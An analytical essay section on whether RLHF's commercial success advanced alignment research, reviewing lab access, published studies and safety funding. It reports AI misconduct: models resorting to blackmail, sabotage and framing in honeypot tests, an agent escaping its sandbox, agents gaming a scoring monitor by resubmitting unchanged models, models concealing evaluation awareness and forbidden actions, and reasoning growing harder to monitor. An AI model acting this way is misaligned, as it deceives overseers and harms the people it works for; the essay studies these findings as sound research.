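The timing counts against RLHF's commercial success as the main explanation. OpenAI depended most on its RLHF specialists in the years around ChatGPT's release, yet during those years Leike couldn't get the chips his team had asked for. The delays came in 2026, when RLHF was routine and many more people could do it. OpenAI's pauses came days or weeks after particular failures.

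Stronger models explain these decisions much better. An agent that can break into another company's servers makes alignment urgent for managers who never thought about it before, however the company trained its first chatbot. Public pressure explains the decisions nearly as well, but it is hard to separate from stronger models because the same incidents are evidence for both. Regulation seems to have mattered less directly. Jain and Amodei both cited safety, not a legal requirement, as the reason for their decisions, though executives on their way to the White House must have had future rules in mind. Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to a specific event, and its founders' long-standing beliefs probably explain more of it.

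RLHF's success may still have helped indirectly. If companies had trained their chatbots by imitation, sold just as many, and built the same agents, they would have had to respond when one of those agents escaped its sandbox. But someone had to notice the escape first. OpenAI noticed within 15 minutes because it had staff whose job was to build alignment monitors and enough computing power to run them. Chatbot sales helped pay for both. OpenAI had a safety team in 2017, before it had a chatbot to sell, so it might have built the monitors anyway, perhaps with fewer people and slower alarms.

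## Experiments and grants: what access to frontier models produced

Defenders of RLHF say its success gave alignment researchers access to frontier models as well as influence. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic can experiment on these models, including unreleased ones. That counts in RLHF's favour only if they learned something outsiders couldn't have. To answer the criticism that RLHF narrowed alignment research, their experiments must also go beyond behavioural training, by studying either tasks that people can't judge or what happens inside the model.

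Outsiders can do a lot without a company's help. They can download an open-weight model, retrain it and study its inner workings. They can also pay to use a company's best released model, though usually only by sending it text and reading the reply. But the company does not share the inner workings of its closed models, their partly trained versions, their training data or its records of how customers use them.

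### A weak teacher for GPT-4

OpenAI's Superalignment team published its best-known experiment in December 2023, five months after the company promised it computing power. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when people supervise an AI much smarter than they are. Nobody could test that directly, so they used a small model in place of the people.

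They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

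If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 0.6 of the gap between the teacher and the large model. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered half of the gap when trained on labels from a teacher about as strong as GPT-2. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think the student has already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so training on the weak labels only has to bring out that knowledge.

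Of the tasks tested, the student models did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model is trained to do. The team concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. It included Leike and Wu, who had worked on InstructGPT, so two of the people who made RLHF a commercial success were publishing evidence that it wouldn't be enough. Christiano had said that research on RLHF should justify itself through work like this.

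It is less obvious that the work in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had to be done at OpenAI. The paper points out that its method works with any pair of weak and strong models, and the researchers released their code. They did, however, need OpenAI for GPT-4's weights and ChatGPT's preference data, and they couldn't have got the reward model result without that data.

The real problem is probably harder than the experiment. A future model will be very good at predicting human mistakes and might learn to reproduce them, whereas GPT-4 had probably learned little about the mistakes a GPT-2-sized model makes. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text by people who were good at the tasks, and no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

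### Training Claude on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic found that models would sometimes resort to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop this. The researchers used three honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave. One invited blackmail, another invited research sabotage, and the third invited the model to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

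The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a very similar temptation, but it helped surprisingly little. New examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Assistant declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
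| Assistant declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, shown in the last row, a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks to them about it. That is very different from an AI agent deciding whether to blackmail an engineer, yet this data did as well as the best of the others with a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

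In other experiments, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had been RLHF on ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools. That had been good enough for a chatbot, but the team mostly blames the lack of tool-use examples for the blackmail. The team also tried using the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to pick out good examples, but it chose worse ones than a language model with written instructions did.

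A company can wrongly conclude that it has fixed a model's misbehavior if it tests only on situations like those used in training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

The experiments used Claude's base models, its reinforcement-learning environments and its reward model, none of which an outsider could get. A related technique doesn't seem to need them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship, trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A commenter in the Hacker News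 thread *Teaching Claude Why* lists open-weight Llama and Qwen models that came out of this work. A university group with the same idea could have done much of it.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a system that does this sort of work by itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix one fault at a time in small open-weight models. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had also worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong study. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score, repeating this process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

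| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
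| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
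| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed. On a single test, a model that was honest 40% of the time would reach about 89% if a method closed 82% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also excluded any method that noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

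For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on larger models. The fix for deception, found on a model with 2 billion parameters, worked on one 4.5 times as large, and the fix for power seeking worked at 4.7 times the original size.

The agents were compared with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to devise a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

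The comparison was unfair to the humans, though. They submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy results also slightly inflates the winning score. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

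They then tried a task closer to a company's real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten failures at once. It closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The setup resembles the weak-to-strong experiment, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was improving, whereas GPT-2 is far weaker than GPT-4.

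A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods in the final results came from cheating, but these agents made little effort to hide it.

Outsiders could have run this study, except for the test on Opus. The small models are free to download, and Opus 4.8 is commercially available. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, so doing this for all ten failures costs less than $10,000, excluding chips.

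It is also entirely behavioural training. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public tests can measure and left out scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement might let an agent's errors through. The agents' methods were also conventional. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, a simplified descendant of RLHF. Wentworth complained that researchers drift toward problems with quick, visible results, and these agents, which cost $4 an hour, can work only on such problems. They might free people to work on harder ones, or they might equally give a company a cheap way to improve the numbers it already publishes.

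### Reading what a model doesn't write

A model that recognises a test can behave well for as long as the test lasts. The scores above would not reveal this, but interpretability might. A language model represents words internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to turn activations into readable sentences. An autoencoder compresses data into a form from which it can rebuild the original, and in this case the compressed form is ordinary text.

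Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings by other means. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those that had access to the method did better than those that didn't.

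By December 2026, Anthropic was using monitors based on such tools to check models in use, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are increasingly needed because reading a model's written reasoning works less well than it did. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

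This is the clearest case in which a company's access matters. Anthropic released the method's code and versions for popular open models, but only Anthropic can run it on Claude while customers are using it.

The same update partly supports the charge of narrowing. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full explanation of how neural networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A count of interpretability papers would not show this change, because the teams are still studying the same topic with less ambitious goals.

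RLHF's profits don't seem to be the reason. Lindsey points to models that attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, which somebody has to investigate now. A critic could answer that companies wouldn't have deployed such models if they hadn't been racing to sell them, but that objection is to the race and would apply even if RLHF had never existed.

### Two questions about each study

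| Work | Did it need a company's access? | Did it go beyond training visible behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study, 2023 | Only for GPT-4's weights and ChatGPT's preference data | Partly. It dealt with teachers who can't judge the answers, but looked only at outputs |
| *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026 | Yes, to test the idea in Claude's own training | Partly. It trained on reasons as well as actions, all of them in visible text |
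| Automated researchers on small models, 2026 | No | No |
| Automated researchers on an early Opus 4.8, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Activations into text, and production monitors, 2026 | Yes for Claude, no for open models | Yes |

In most of these cases, people outside the labs could have had the idea and tried it on a smaller model. Access let the researchers check that it still worked on a system people use, and then apply it there. This benefit is real but more modest than the defenders sometimes claim. An alignment method makes frontier models safer only if someone applies it to them, and Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5.

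The critics are about half right. If "narrowing" means that company researchers only make chatbots agreeable, the table contradicts it. But only the interpretability work examines a model's internals, and the cheapest and most productive study is also the one most focused on behaviour.

These are also studies the companies chose to publish, and all report some success. A fair test of what access produced would include projects that failed or that a manager turned down for lack of chips.

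#### Does the training carry over?

Lindsey also writes in the update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, other Anthropic researchers had announced training that generalized strikingly well.

The two statements can both be true. *Teaching Claude Why* describes several kinds of training that carried over, while training on close copies of the test mostly didn't. Lindsey also wrote "often", not "always". But the earlier experiments used three honeypots and a broader automated check, mostly on models that Anthropic had trained by 2025. Kutasov and colleagues warned that they had no systematic evidence about stronger models and couldn't rule out dangerous situations that their tests missed. The attacks on real systems in 2026 suggest that such situations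 exist.

The same caution applies to the automated researchers' results. Their methods passed an unfamiliar test of the same fault, such as a new test for deception, which requires much less generalization than going from giving advice to resisting blackmail. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would last through the long round of reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model goes through.

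Companies' researchers have found training that sometimes generalises, and have learned where it doesn't, but the defenders can't yet say that access has produced a method anyone should rely on.

### What people managed without a lab job

Probably the best-known alignment finding of 2025 came from outside the big companies. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them at universities and small non-profits, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, using a service that OpenAI sells to anyone. The model then gave malicious answers, including that AI should enslave people, about a fifth of the time when asked a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and found a weaker effect in an open-weight Qwen model.

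Like *Teaching Claude Why*, this work studies how training in one situation changes behaviour in another. Researchers needed to be able to pay for model access more than they needed a job at an AI lab, but they still depended on OpenAI having a frontier model and choosing to sell that kind of access.

A second example concerns explaining a whole network, a goal that the companies' interpretability teams have moved away from. Many researchers believe that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make individual neurons nearly useless for explaining a model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, disagrees after examining the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. According to a summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.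 If Cammarata is right, explaining a whole network may be much more feasible than people had assumed.

That is still a working hypothesis, and its most hopeful version is very speculative. Cammarata is also only partly an outsider, since he belonged to the group whose early work popularized the packing theory. But he didn't need permission to study Qwen, and he is pursuing the long-range question while bigger teams turn to urgent ones.

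Theoretical work needs even less access to frontier models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses proofs and modest tests to study OpenAI's experiment. It traces the student's errors mainly to the weak teacher and the student's training objective. Training for too long makes the errors worse because the student starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student must outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

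Public tools have made research outside the companies easier. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the inner workings of open models, covers 8.6 million neurons in nine models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts that move information between words) in 37 models. It also hosts Anthropic's method for turning activations into text. Outside researchers therefore get some of the benefit of the companies' access when the companies choose to share it.

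Researchers can do good alignment work without a lab job, but they need one to study a closed model's internals or to test a fix in the training of a model that millions of people will use. That access will matter more to the extent that dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models, as Christiano expects.

### Company money for outsiders

Companies can also pay for research without hiring the researcher, which should draw fewer people away from other work. The terms of the funding affect how independent the research is.

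In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, called *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Universities, non-profits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million each. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI especially wanted people new to the field.

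OpenAI named weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight as its favourite topics, then gave a longer list of others. Several researchers who wrote the weak-to-strong study also worked on the grants, so they were in effect inviting others to take up their own agenda. Critics of RLHF could hardly object to that agenda, because OpenAI said in the announcement that RLHF might no longer be sufficient for superhuman systems.

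OpenAI's next big offer to outsiders was its 2026 Safety Fellowship. OpenAI lists the priority areas as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of agents and serious misuse, "among others". Interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation are no longer on the list. A fellow might still get to work on them, but the change between the two announcements suggests that OpenAI had become more interested in problems with its current products.

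Fellows work with an OpenAI mentor from September 2026 to February 2027 and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* puts the pay at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Together these come to about $150,000 over the programme, as much as the 2023 student fellowship paid for a year.

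Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive credits for OpenAI's API. These let them query a model but not inspect its internals, and fellows don't get access to the company's internal systems. Any customer can buy the same API access, though fellows get it free and also have a mentor.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported on the company's dissolved safety teams, and the timing attracted some suspicion. The New Yorker article may have determined the date of the announcement, but it can't have prompted the fellowship itself, because arranging mentors and office space takes more than a few hours.

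Anthropic's fellowship pays the same weekly rate and supports work on alignment, interpretability and AI security, usually with published results, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). It can also provide greater access to models. Chen belonged to the programme, and the study of automated researchers included an unreleased version of Claude. However, fellows are somewhat less independent because they work under Anthropic's staff.

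Companies have less control over how their money is spent when they give to a fund that someone else runs. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. The institute runs the selection process, so a company's contribution may well pay for research the company would not have commissioned.

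#### Compared with philanthropy

For someone choosing between programmes, the company ones pay best.

| Programme | Pay per month | Computing per month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships | About $16,700 | About $15,000 |
| Astra, at the non-profit Constellation | $8,400 | About $15,000 |
| MATS | About $5,400, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 |

*Astra Fellowship*, a listing for effective altruists, gives the figures for Astra. Astra's computing budget matches the companies', so they differ mainly in the stipend. A fellow studying an open-weight model could do the same experiments at Astra for half the pay.

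Philanthropists have given more in total than these company schemes. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months, four times as much as OpenAI's grants of 2023. It also published a list of the research it wanted, so researchers who want to choose their own topics gain little by avoiding companies. But a donor has no product to sell, so it has good reason to fund work that companies neglect, as Delaney and colleagues advised, while a company gains more from research it can use. Donors still have to rely on a company to provide an unfinished version of Claude for experiments.
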